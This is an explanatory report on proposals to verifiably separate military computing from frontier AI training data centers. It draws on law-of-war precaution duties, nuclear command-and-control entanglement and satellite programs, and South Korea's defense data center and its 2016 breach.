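# Verifiably Separating Military Workloads from Frontier AI Training Compute

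## What would be separated, and what proving it means

The idea of verifiably separating military and civilian AI computing draws on arms control and the law of war. A state would move its defense and intelligence computing to facilities that it declares to other states, away from the data centers that train the most capable AI models, and a rival could check that it had done so. Today the same companies often handle both kinds of work. The US Defense Department buys cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability program. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the same data centers carry both military and civilian workloads, a fact that drew wide attention after Iranian drones hit Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026.

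### Training, inference and weights

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights, which are set during training. A program feeds the model a batch of text or other data, compares the model's output with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, occupies many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Each update pools results from all of those chips, so engineers normally put them close together and join them with very fast links, forming a cluster. The largest sites need electricity on the scale of gigawatts, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The computing that goes into frontier training has roughly doubled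 every six months over the past decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

Running the finished model is called inference. One copy of a model needs only a few servers to answer requests, and a company that wants to serve millions of people runs many copies. The copies can be anywhere, because a trained model is a file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in under three minutes.

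Training and inference therefore tend to happen in different places. Inference often has to be quick, so operators prefer to run it near users. Brookings describes training runs as far less dependent on location. Armies try to bring computing close to the fighting for the same reason that operators put inference near users. A defense ministry can thus use a model every day without sending any jobs to the cluster that trained it.

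Most proposals for checking on AI start from computing power because the chips are much harder to move unnoticed than the file is. The UN board points out that compute, unlike data and algorithms, is physical, so outsiders can detect it, count it and restrict access to it. Few firms have enough of it to matter, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Most organizations that use such chips rent them. Hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centers for many customers, sell computing by the hour. A customer requests a certain amount of storage or processing, and the hyperscaler's software chooses the machines. The software may put two unrelated customers on one server, and it may use a different server the next day.

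### What a military uses the machines for

"Military workload" covers any computing job run for a defense or intelligence service, and the jobs differ a great deal.

The oldest kind of military workload is ordinary data storage and analysis, which covers personnel files, maps, logistics, intercepted messages and the software that searches them. Much of it needs no AI chips. A newer kind is inference, in which an intelligence service runs a trained model to translate, summarize or pick out targets. Both can run on the same commercial cloud. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a Just Security legal analysis of the Gulf strikes, cites reports that Israel's signals intelligence unit used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and to run an OpenAI language model. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in 2025.

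The remaining kind is training on classified data. A ministry could train a model from scratch, but it is much cheaper to fine-tune a finished one, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized dataset. Fine-tuning produces new weights that may retain traces of the classified data, so the ministry has to guard them as closely as the data itself.

Separating military work from frontier training compute poses different problems for different workloads. Ordinary storage can move to ordinary servers with little effect on AI. Inference needs AI chips, but not a frontier cluster. Military fine-tuning performs the same arithmetic on the same chips as civilian training, and differs only in the data and the customer.

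### Levels of separation

Two workloads can be "separate" in several senses, and much disagreement about separation comes from people meaning different things by the word. The levels below run from the weakest physical division to the strongest, followed by two kinds of division that do not depend on distance.

| Level | What it keeps apart | What both users still share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | Files, passwords, encryption keys and permissions, all by means of software | Everything physical, sometimes the same chip an hour apart |
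| Servers | Processors and memory | The hall, its network equipment and its cooling |
| Halls | Racks, local network and the door that staff must pass | The building, its power supply and any fire in it |
| Buildings or sites | The structure itself; at separate sites, also the perimeter and usually the substation | The company, its engineers and its control software |
| Operating companies | Staff, management systems and commercial interests | Chip suppliers and, quite possibly, the AI model |
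| Models | The weights, and the data that shaped them | Published research, methods and hardware designs |

A state could meet the requirement in either of the last two rows without meeting the others. For example, a ministry might own a data center on an army base and staff it with soldiers, but run the same model there that civilians use. Or a civilian model and a military model with nothing in common might run on neighboring servers.

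Real arrangements fall at various points in the table. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centers that the US Defense Department can send to places with little infrastructure. The military workloads have their own buildings but share a provider with civilian ones. South Korea built a Defense Integrated Data Center to keep sensitive documents and operational plans entirely separate from civilian services. The government cloud regions that hyperscalers reserve for public agencies lie somewhere in between.

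The level of separation needed depends on the threat. Good separation of accounts and servers may be enough to stop a thief who rents space on the same cloud. It does not protect against a drone strike, since Just Security observes that a physical attack is unlikely to damage one server and spare the rest of the building. Strategists use the term entanglement for cases where an attack on one function also damages another, a problem they know best from nuclear command systems. Even putting the workloads on separate continents does not keep a capable model from spreading into weapons if the same weights run in both places.

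The law of war bears on the choice through the duty of passive precautions, which requires a party to a conflict to do what is feasible to protect its own civilians from the effects of attacks, for example by keeping military assets away from them. Just Security derives three possible measures for data centers. A state can avoid facilities that serve civilians. It can use private companies but keep its classified data in physically separate centers. Where neither is possible, it can at least keep military work out of centers that hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records. The last measure is weaker than anything in the table from halls downward, because military work can still share a building with less critical civilian data.

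How far the duty goes is unsettled. McKenzie and Massingham call entirely separate military and civilian networks the simplest way to comply in *Taking care*, but add that the internet's interconnection makes this impossible in at least some circumstances. UNIDIR leaves open whether feasible precautions require strict physical separation of data centers. Timing also matters, because nobody can move a large data center once a war has begun. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about location and protection may determine the risks civilians later face.

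### What "verifiable" adds

A state can separate its computing without telling anyone. South Korea, for example, did not need a foreign inspector's approval to open its defense data center. But the UN board defines verification as the ability of one party "to attest to the actions of another party", and here the party attesting is a rival with good reason to suspect deception.

A state would first declare, for example, that four sites hold all of its military AI computing, that they contain a certain number of chips, and that its civilian data centers do no military AI computing. A declared facility is a site whose location, equipment and purpose a state has reported in this way. The declaration makes two different claims, and the rival state then needs evidence for each.

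One claim concerns the four military sites. Inspectors could visit and count the chips, but the state is unlikely to let them watch the work. The likely arrangement is a closed military site where inspectors count the equipment, its quantity is capped, and the workloads stay private. The other claim is that no military work runs anywhere else. The rival has to satisfy itself that no fifth site exists and that no defense job is running in any of the civilian data centers it knows about.

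There are familiar methods for detecting the fifth site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests satellite and infrared images, records from suppliers of data center equipment, and checks of buildings against their designs. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses such checks, which could expose hidden rooms. A defense job in a known civilian data center is harder to detect because the building and chips are supposed to be there. The customer's identity would break the agreement, and overhead images can't show it.

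Existing security technology doesn't already solve this problem. Cloud companies have spent years learning to keep one customer's secrets from another, but verification requires showing a rival that something is absent, and the two goals partly conflict. Strong encryption stops the hyperscaler's own staff from reading a ministry's files, but it also stops an inspector from telling whether an encrypted job belongs to a ministry or a bank. An official certificate that a military network has no connection to a civilian one may satisfy the general who asked for it, but a foreign government would want to know who signed it and who built the measuring equipment.

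The UN board calls the wider problem a "transparency-security tradeoff" because even basic facts, such as a site's location or capacity, can reveal strategically valuable information. It also says that between geopolitical rivals, the hardware would have to detect tampering, and several countries would have to audit it for back doors. The board lists military use among the things a system might verify but does not explain how. One of its suggestions is data centers that rival states build and guard jointly. These would avoid some of the distrust, but only for work that both states were willing to bring there.

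Separation can also make AI development easier to verify, apart from any protection it gives civilians. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalog of possible measures, includes a rule against placing AI data centers inside sensitive military facilities, because inspections there could leak military information. It also includes a rule against mixing AI and non-AI computing at one site, because other power-hungry work would undermine any check based on the site's total electricity use. It rates this second rule as highly feasible. A state that followed both rules could open its civilian clusters to inspectors with less risk of exposing military information, but it would still have to account to its rival for what happened at its military bases.

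### An imagined campus

A hypothetical campus that draws 1 gigawatt helps to keep the levels apart. A hyperscaler runs it and leases 5% of its capacity to a defense ministry. The rest is used to train a frontier model and serve commercial customers. The size is realistic. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes government commitments to multiple-gigawatt projects in Saudi Arabia and Oman.

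The ministry's share is 50 megawatts. If each chip, with its part of the cooling and networking, uses about 2 kilowatts (an assumed round figure), the campus holds 500,000 chips and the ministry can use 25,000 of them. If coordination losses are ignored, a job that would take the whole campus 5 days would take the ministry's share 100 days, so the lease is big enough for serious training as well as for storage and inference.

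With separation only by account, the ministry's 25,000 chips are not a fixed set, and the software runs its jobs on whichever chips are free. Separation by server fixes which chips the ministry uses but leaves them scattered across the campus. Separation by hall or building puts them together behind one entrance, perhaps in one of twenty equal buildings, but they still draw power from the campus substation. Separation by site moves them off the campus, though the hyperscaler might run the new site too. None of these arrangements determines which model the ministry uses, and it may well be the one trained on the other 95% of the campus.

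A rival would want to know whether the ministry's true share of this campus is 5% or 25%, whether that share includes training, and whether the ministry has really left if it announces that it has.

### Where the idea stands

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have formally proposed an agreement to separate military workloads from frontier training compute, with or without inspection. The United States and China did agree in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement, as reported, covers where military computing takes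 place.

UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that UN delegations discussing digital threats in July 2026 raised the disruption of data centers as a strategic risk. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked the same forum's working groups to study better protection for data centers that military operations may endanger, without specifying a remedy, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*. The one recent idea between governments about a specific data center would have them share it. Sherman (2026), in *Did the United States and Russia Just Agree to Collaborate*, examines this idea, a joint US-Russian facility raised in wider negotiations, and considers it a threat to US security.

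The debate is, for now, mostly among researchers and lawyers, and it has four main positions. On the imagined campus, supporters of separation would move the ministry's 50 megawatts to a declared site of its own. A second group thinks this would not solve the problem, because training a frontier model is itself a military activity and the other 950 megawatts are as strategic as anything the ministry rents. Defenders of shared computing would keep the lease as it is, partly because commercial clouds offer armed forces chips and storage that they could not easily obtain themselves. Others would monitor every cluster above a certain size, including military ones, regardless of who the customer is.

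## The precedent of nuclear and conventional command systems

Nuclear strategists made the case for separating shared systems long before anyone applied it to data centers. James Acton (2019), in *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?*, credits the American political scientist John Steinbruner with first calling the problem "entanglement" in 2000. Steinbruner was thinking of a war between the United States and Russia in Central Europe, where even a minor conventional war could damage the nearby early-warning radars on which Russia's nuclear deterrent depends.

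Steinbruner's problem was one of location. Acton, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional operations, though it may be in orbit or thousands of miles from the fighting. Nuclear strategists call such equipment dual-use, a term that in most other fields refers to civilian and military uses. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) is the main statement of the argument.

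### How a conventional attack could turn nuclear

A nuclear command system consists of sensors that detect an incoming attack, people who decide how to respond, and links that carry their orders to the forces. During the Cold War, an enemy generally needed nuclear weapons to destroy any part of this system (Acton, 2018, *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*). Cyber operations, precise conventional missiles and antisatellite weapons have since put the same equipment at risk in a conventional war.

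Acton (2019) argues in *For Better or for Worse* that other changes have made such attacks more likely and more harmful. The US command system, and probably the Russian and Chinese ones, increasingly relies on dual-use equipment. Cost-cutting after the Cold War removed many American backups. All three militaries are also developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on an enemy's command systems.

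Suppose that in a conventional war, one side destroys a satellite to stop it from helping the other side's conventional forces. The satellite also has a nuclear function, which the attack unintentionally disrupts. Acton calls this an incidental attack. It could lead to nuclear escalation in three ways.

One risk is crisis instability, in which a state that fears losing its nuclear forces has a reason to use them first. China appears to be considering a posture of launching its missiles while an attack is still on its way, which depends on working sensors. If the United States struck those sensors for conventional reasons, Beijing might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them.

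Acton identified two further routes. In one, "misinterpreted warning", the target mistakes the incidental attack for preparation for a nuclear one. The mistake is easy to make because an enemy planning a nuclear strike would also want to blind its opponent first. With cyber operations, the target may also mistake espionage for a destructive attack.

The "damage-limitation window" concerns American plans to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible before they can reach their targets. These operations depend on good warning and communications. If US leaders expected to lose both, they might fear that waiting until the war turned nuclear would be too late, and escalate while they still could. In a preface added after publication, Acton says he does not expect such operations to succeed, because Russia and China could still retaliate. The danger is that leaders in a large war would be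 reluctant to give up the option, perhaps because they did not understand how ineffective it would be.

### The example of early-warning satellites

Infrared sensors on a satellite about 22,000 miles up can detect the hot plume from a missile's rocket motor against the background of the Earth. The United States launched the first satellites of its Defense Support Program in 1970 to deter a Soviet first strike. By 1991 it was using them to detect shorter-range missiles launched in Iraq (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Their successor, the Space Based Infrared System, supports missile defense and battlefield intelligence as well as missile warning, according to Space Systems Command, the US Space Force's procurement arm.

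In Acton's scenario, Russia fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe, and US defenses shoot many of them down with help from warning satellites. Russia attacks the satellites to get its missiles through. This leaves the United States less able to detect a nuclear launch, and Washington could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Even a small attack might have this effect. William Shelton, a senior US general, acknowledged in 2014 that losing a single warning satellite could leave the United States unable to watch all potential launches continuously.

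In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States threatened to consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on warning and command systems. Acton thinks this threat is disproportionate and therefore not credible, since an attack on satellites would almost certainly kill nobody. He concedes that the threat would make some sense if the satellites had only a nuclear function, because an enemy would then attack them only to prepare for nuclear war. If the satellites also serve conventional forces, an enemy might attack them to weaken those forces instead, and the United States can't easily tell which reason applies.

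The argument is plausible but untested. No nuclear power has attacked another's warning satellites in a war, so the evidence consists of military doctrines, weapons programs and the design of the satellites. Bahney and Péczeli of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory note in *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* that the major powers have for decades fielded missiles and aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, without nuclear escalation. They nevertheless agree with Acton about satellites, and they consider shared command and warning systems more dangerous than shared weapons or bases.

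The fewer satellites a system relies on, the fewer an attacker needs to destroy to disable it. In 2018, Acton warned that once the United States had retired its older systems, it would rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with a handful of aircraft and ground stations as backup. The Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026, leaving the Space Based Infrared System, which has six satellites according to Breaking Defense (2025). *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, puts the total at ten because it also counts sensors carried on other satellites. The figure for communications has risen from four to six. These six satellites form the Advanced Extremely High Frequency constellation and weigh more than six tons each, according to Air & Space Forces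 Magazine's *USSF Brings Acquisition Reforms to New Nuclear Command and Control Program*.

### Objections to building two systems

Acton gives two reasons to doubt the obvious remedy, which is to build one command system for nuclear operations and another for everything else. He calls the idea "superficially attractive." One reason is cost, since a state would have to buy more satellites if each could serve only nuclear or only conventional forces.

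His other reason is that many missiles, such as China's DF-26, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and nobody can tell which while the missile is in flight. A satellite reserved for nuclear warning would have to report every launch of such a missile, and the same report would help conventional defenses intercept it. An enemy firing conventional missiles would therefore gain by destroying the satellite, even if its owner called it nuclear-only.

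This difficulty affects warning more than communications. No one can limit a warning satellite to detecting nuclear missiles, but the owner of a communication satellite can decide which forces receive the equipment to use it.

Bahney and Péczeli object that separation reduces the risk of escalation only if the other side believes in it. A separation that the other side doubts could be worse than none. Suppose the United States moved its nuclear communications to dedicated satellites, but China still thought the satellites also served conventional forces. China might attack them to win a conventional battle. The United States, knowing that the satellites carried only nuclear communications, would have more reason to expect a nuclear attack than if they had been shared.

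One answer is to build the limits into hardware that outsiders can observe. A warning satellite with a small sensor, or one in a more distant orbit, would produce images too coarse to be much use in a conventional battle. A rival could confirm this because the limit would come from the sensor's size or the satellite's position and would be hard to change. Bahney and Péczeli find no equivalent for communications. A very slow link would be somewhat more useful for nuclear orders than for conventional operations, but its owner would have no obvious way to prove that it was slow or would stay slow.

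Some states may not want to separate the two functions. An enemy may hesitate to attack conventional forces if doing so risks hitting nuclear ones. Bahney and Péczeli write that China probably mixed its forces for other reasons but has since discovered this benefit, and may believe that separation would leave its conventional forces more exposed. Acton suspects that the United States and other countries have failed to act simply because few people in their defense ministries have recognized the danger.

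### Dispersal as the alternative

Acton would spread the warning function across perhaps 20 or 30 small sensors instead of separating the systems. The sensors would be placed on satellites built for other purposes, potentially civilian as well as military. An enemy that destroyed three of 30 sensors would remove a tenth of the system, compared with half if it destroyed three of six dedicated satellites. The United States did something similar for communications during the Cold War with its AFSATCOM system.

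Small sensors would be less capable than large ones, a drawback Acton accepts. He suggests that hosting might save enough money to keep a few dedicated satellites, but he would choose the hosted sensors if the United States could not have both. Dispersal also increases entanglement in one respect, because every satellite that hosts a sensor acquires a nuclear function. An attack on a commercial satellite could then slightly damage nuclear warning.

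The United States has since begun to disperse its warning satellites, mostly by building many new ones instead of placing sensors on existing ones. According to GAO, the satellites in high orbit are attractive targets because they are few and stay over the same spot on the Earth. Space Systems Command plans 12 satellites in medium orbit and then 10 more advanced ones. The first nine should launch in early 2027, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In low orbit, the Defense Department plans 616 satellites to track missiles and relay data.

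Low-orbit networks need so many satellites partly because each one sees less of the Earth. Four satellites in high orbit can provide about the same coverage as eight in medium orbit or 72 in low orbit. Low-orbit satellites also last only about five years. The Defense Department plans to spend nearly $35 billion on its low-orbit network through fiscal year 2029, and GAO found that the department does not know the lifetime cost of the warning and tracking part. GAO also found that the agency in charge had overestimated how ready some of the technology was, which added to delays.

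The plans also still include large warning satellites. The United States finished building the first of two new ones for high orbit in January 2026, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) put its launch no earlier than October. Plans for two more, meant to watch the polar regions, are uncertain. Breaking Defense reports that the Space Force's budget request for fiscal year 2027 contained no money for them, although Congress had restored $436 million after a similar request the year before.

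None of this separates nuclear warning from conventional operations. The second group of medium-orbit satellites will also provide "battlespace awareness and technical intelligence", according to Space Systems Command's *USSF’s Resilient Missile Warning Program Achieves Critical Design Milestone*. An enemy in a conventional war will still have reasons to attack these satellites, but will need to destroy more of them to deprive the United States of missile warning.

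### The split in military satellite communications

The United States is separating strategic from tactical satellite communications. Its AEHF satellites carry both strategic messages, mainly for nuclear forces, and tactical messages for troops, ships and aircraft. Defense officials were already discussing a split when only three of the six satellites were in orbit, according to Intelsat's *Spreading Critical DoD Space Capabilities Over More Satellites*. Intelsat argued that a split might protect both functions better, but it is a satellite operator and had a commercial interest in the new satellites that would result.

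The nuclear mission will go to the Evolved Strategic SATCOM program. Its early plans left out the signal format designed for protected tactical communications, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). In July 2025 the Space Force gave Boeing a $2.8 billion contract for the first two satellites, with an option for two more. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards $2.4B Contract for New Nuclear Command and Control Satellites* reports that Boeing should deliver the first pair by 2031 and that initial service should begin by 2032. The satellites alone may eventually cost around $12 billion.

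A separate family of systems will carry tactical messages. One of them, Protected Tactical SATCOM-Global, relies on commercial satellite designs to save time and money. GAO describes a plan for 24 satellites, with the first launch in 2028. The program's software should cost $66 million, or 1.85% of the total, which implies a total of roughly $3.6 billion. According to ExecutiveBiz, the Space Force has chosen Viasat and Intelsat's government business to develop the first two operational satellites. *Viasat Secures PTS-G U.S. Space Force SSC Swarm 1 Contract* (Holmes, 2026) reports that Viasat confirmed its contract in June 2026.

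The Space Force says it is separating tactical from nuclear satellite communications to make them more resilient. Once tactical traffic has its own satellites, it can be spread over many relatively cheap ones, and an enemy trying to cut off troops will have less reason to attack the nuclear links.

The objections still apply. The United States is paying for two systems, and the nuclear one will begin with only two to four satellites, no more than the numbers that worried Acton in 2018. Russia and China would also have to believe that the new satellites carry only nuclear traffic, which Bahney and Péczeli think would be hard to prove. Nuclear and conventional traffic will continue to share AEHF into the early 2030s.

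### Which parts of the argument depend on nuclear weapons

All three of Acton's routes to nuclear war require a nuclear function. Crisis instability requires forces that a state could lose by waiting. Misinterpreted warning requires that a nuclear attack be possible and that the target could mistake a conventional attack for one. Damage limitation requires an enemy arsenal to destroy. Without these conditions, an attack on a shared system could still be damaging and provoke retaliation, but it would not threaten a state's nuclear deterrent, so the case for paying for a second system would be weaker.

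When two functions share equipment, an enemy who wants to stop one has a reason to attack equipment that the other also needs, and the victim may not know which function the enemy was after. Building separate hardware does not fully separate the functions if both rely on a single output, such as a report of a missile launch. Separation changes an enemy's choice of targets only if the enemy believes the functions are separate, whereas dispersal can limit the damage regardless of what the enemy believes. Because these points depend only on sharing, they could apply to data centers that military and civilian users share, even where no nuclear system is involved.

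## The case for separate military data centers

Lawyers and civil society groups make the fullest case for separate military data centers, and their main concern is the civilians who depend on the cloud. Iran's strikes on Amazon sites in the Gulf made their argument urgent, and *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also reports attacks on data centers in Russia and Ukraine. Another argument, closer to Acton's about nuclear command systems, is that an enemy can keep a war limited more easily if it can tell military computing from everything else.

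### How a military customer makes a building a target

The law of war treats every object as either civilian or a military objective. A building becomes a military objective if it makes an "effective contribution" to military action and if destroying it would give the attacker a "definite military advantage" at the time. Just Security concludes that a data center that stores intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI clearly makes such a contribution. Backup copies elsewhere reduce the advantage of destroying one center, but they don't change its contribution.

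A building can become a target even if the armed forces use only part of it. On the imagined campus, the ministry's 25,000 chips might fill one of twenty equal buildings, which an enemy could then lawfully attack. If software instead spreads the ministry's jobs across all twenty, the enemy could argue that each building is a lawful target. To destroy the ministry's 50 megawatts of computing, it would then have to destroy 950 megawatts of civilian computing as well.

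States disagree about how much an attacker must do to protect the civilian part of a shared building. If the parts of a building can't be attacked separately, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as military, so the attacker doesn't have to count damage to the civilian servers inside when weighing civilian harm against military gain. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count that damage and avoid it where possible, perhaps by using a cyber operation instead of a bomb.

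Even the Red Cross's reading gives civilian computing limited protection. An attacker has to consider only the harm it can foresee, and outsiders can seldom find out which services a data center hosts. Mere inconvenience also doesn't count. In Just Security's example, people in Dubai losing access to their bank accounts would count only if this led to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

The same analysis also suggests that separate sites would be enough to keep civilian data centers civilian. A company's contract with the armed forces does not make all of its buildings targets, because a building must itself serve the military to be one. Amazon could therefore run military sites without making its civilian sites targets. A data center is also not a target just because it trained a model before the war, although one that is still updating the military's model would be. On this view, a frontier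 cluster could remain civilian even if an army ran the finished model somewhere else.

### Three precautions

The attacker's duties only weakly protect civilians in a shared building, so supporters of separation turn to the defender's duty of passive precautions. Legal writers have paid much less attention to the defender than to the attacker, according to *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017).

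A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the defender's duty. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined it, but Just Security treats the duty as customary law, which binds them anyway. Just Security also cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to international law in cyberspace, which says states should separate, compartmentalize or otherwise shield civilian data and systems. Just Security derives three measures for data centers, some more demanding than others.

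The strictest standard is to avoid data centers that serve civilians, including civilian government agencies. An army that shared a government cloud region with the tax office would not meet it.

Keeping only classified data in physically separate centers is a weaker requirement than separating all military work. Unclassified military work could stay in a shared building and might still make that building a target.

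If a state separates military work only from critical civilian services, an attack might interrupt video streaming but not affect patient records. The ministry could stay on the imagined campus if the hospitals and banks were elsewhere. The hyperscaler would have to restrict where the hospitals' and banks' jobs run, though, because software that moves jobs freely between buildings could put them back alongside the ministry's.

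### How much separation to ask for

In *Bombing Clouds*, a paper for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, Buzatu (2026) recommends that states separate military from civilian cloud infrastructure "as far as feasible". Where they can't separate it fully, she wants them to compartmentalize military data, models and the software that runs and coordinates them. She also wants an end to using large commercial clouds by default for sensitive military AI when the same buildings support important civilian services.

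UNIDIR is more cautious. It leaves open whether the law requires strict physical separation, and whether a data center's host state, the state that benefits from it or the company that runs it should act. The practical problem is clearer. Hyperscalers plan for natural disasters and cyberattacks, but they don't design their data centers to withstand military attack, and a campus the size of a small city is hard to hide and very expensive to defend. A ministry with a smaller site of its own would have less to protect.

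SMEX, a digital rights organization that works in West Asia and North Africa, takes the strongest position. It says that data centers should not be lawful targets at all, and that governments, operators and tenants must keep them from becoming so. It asks for a "clear firewall" between military and civilian uses, through regulation and operators' own policies, and for openness about who is responsible for what happens inside. Including tenants makes sense because many data center owners in the Gulf rent space and power to companies that bring their own servers, and may not know whose jobs run in their buildings.

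If military use can already make a data center a lawful target, SMEX's general statement that data centers are not lawful targets describes the law it would like to have rather than current law. Its call for separation doesn't depend on that statement and is easier to defend.

### Deciding before a war

Klonowska and Schmitt stress decisions made in peacetime. In an August 2026 post on a Red Cross blog, Grigaitė shows what such decisions might involve, although her example is a military training area in Lithuania rather than a data center. The Lithuanian armed forces compared seven possible sites and considered how many people lived in each. The site they chose reportedly had twelve residential buildings and one commercial building.

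Grigaitė objects that the government's published explanation gave no figures for the population around the site, or for its distance from power, water and medical facilities. The law sets no minimum distance, but she argues that planners should consider the weapons an enemy would probably use and the density of the surrounding population, and explain how they did so. By that standard, moving the ministry's servers to a new building across the road from a hospital would replace one danger to civilians with another.

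### Keeping a war limited

Suppose a rival wants to disable the ministry's target-selection software during a small war. It can't do this on the shared campus without also damaging the cluster that trains the country's leading AI model and the servers its banks use. The government might conclude that the rival was trying to wreck its economy or cripple its AI program, and respond accordingly. If the ministry's computing were at its own declared site, the rival could attack that site and leave the campus alone. The government could then take the undamaged campus as a sign that the war was still limited.

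The United States has not settled how it would handle the same problem if it were the attacker. In *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*, Rough (2025) asks whether a preemptive cyberattack on a Chinese hyperscale data center that hosts military AI training would be an act of war, a necessary deterrent or a proportionate response. He warns that without agreed rules, leaders will improvise in a crisis and may miscalculate. He wants American doctrine to explain how to distinguish government-owned facilities from commercial clouds that host an adversary's military capabilities. Such a rule would be easier to apply if the adversary already ran its military and commercial workloads in separate data centers.

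Shared clouds can also spread a war to neutral countries. UNIDIR points out that military jobs may run there, which could lead an enemy to attack. The United States already limits this risk by requiring its defense contractors to store data inside the country, unless the data is on Defense Department premises or an official authorizes an exception. The rule doesn't keep military data out of civilian buildings in the United States.

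The stability argument, unlike the civilian-protection argument, is weakened by the possibility that separation might make a limited attack more likely, since a strike that harms few civilians is easier to order. Bahney and Péczeli raised the same possibility about Chinese missile forces, which may gain some protection from being mixed. But a state that mixes military and civilian computing to deter attack is using its civilians' services as cover, which the duty of passive precautions exists to prevent. Separation looks better for a state that expects an enemy to attack its military computing anyway.

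### South Korea's defense data center

Just Security and Buzatu both cite South Korea's Defense Integrated Data Center, which the defense ministry runs directly, as a working example. According to Rough, it brought together more than a thousand systems from the army, navy, air force and ministry to make them easier to manage. These systems came from scattered military computer centers, so we can learn little from the project about how hard it would be to move military work out of a commercial cloud.

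North Korean hackers broke into the center in 2016. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea stole classified data* cites a South Korean lawmaker, Rhee Cheol-hee, who dated the break-in to September 2016, and eWeek dates it to August and September. Just Security gives the year as 2017, possibly because the facts came out slowly. Defense ministry investigators blamed North Korea in May 2017, according to SOFREP, and North Korea denied responsibility. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)* records that South Korean officials confirmed the extent of the theft that October.

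The hackers took about 235 gigabytes of documents, including Operational Plan 5015, the South Korean and American plan for all-out war with North Korea. The military kept its internal network separate from the internet, but the hackers had hidden malicious code in security software it bought from a South Korean firm. They crossed into the internal network through a computer that was also connected to the internet. According to Business Insider, Rhee said the connector between the two networks should have been removed right after maintenance work. IBTimes UK's *North Korean hackers accessed 'war plans' detailing US military response to conflict* reports that the malware infected roughly 2,000 computers on the internet side and 700 on the internal network.

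Just Security counts the episode in favor of separation because the attack did not affect civilian data or services. This is weak evidence because the hackers wanted to copy files, which probably would not have interrupted civilian services on a shared cloud either. A separate site protects civilians mainly against bombs and fire, and this site has not been bombed.

The breach is better evidence of the risks of a central site, because gathering so many systems in one place gave a successful intruder more to steal. Physical damage would also be worse at a central site. Rough notes that a fire at one French data center in 2021 took about 3.6 million websites offline. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centers geographically. A ministry could do this with several dedicated sites, although each would add to the cost and give inspectors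 another place to visit.

The forgotten connector also matters for verification. Under the military's rules the two networks were separate, but for a time they were connected. A foreign inspector who relied on the ministry's network plans would have wrongly certified that they were separate, even though nobody at the ministry was trying to deceive anyone.

In October 2026, South Korea's government began planning a Defense AI Data Center to pool AI computing now scattered across the armed forces, and it expects to finish the plan in the second half of 2027, according to *육·해·공에 흩어진 GPU 통합…국방AI데이터센터 밑그림 착수* (강, 2026). *국방 AI, 군사비밀 데이터까지 활용…전군 플랫폼 새로 짠다* (이, 2026) reports that the government also wants a shared platform by 2027 on which all the armed forces can train AI with classified data. Hanwha Aerospace, a private weapons maker, is building another defense AI data center in Changwon and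 plans to open it in July 2028, according to *병력 감소에 커지는 AI 역할…한화, 국방 데이터센터 구축* (류, 2026).

The separation won't extend to the models. *국방부 "민간 모델로 한국형 통합 플랫폼 구축"…비용·데이터 장벽 극복* (남, 2026) reports that the ministry intends to adapt civilian language models for defense because it considers this more realistic, given its budget and schedule, than developing its own. The ministry also does some of its AI work with civilians. In October it opened a research center for military robots in Pangyo Techno Valley, a technology district south of Seoul, according to *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026). It set up the center with a university to connect military, academic and industrial research, which would be harder to do from a remote base.

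### What is feasible

A state judging which precautions are feasible may consider whether its military operations will succeed. Israel argues that large technology companies give it computing and storage that it could not get from state-owned data centers alone. Commercial clouds will often be better than a ministry's own data centers, so a state could use this argument to excuse almost any mixing of military and civilian workloads.

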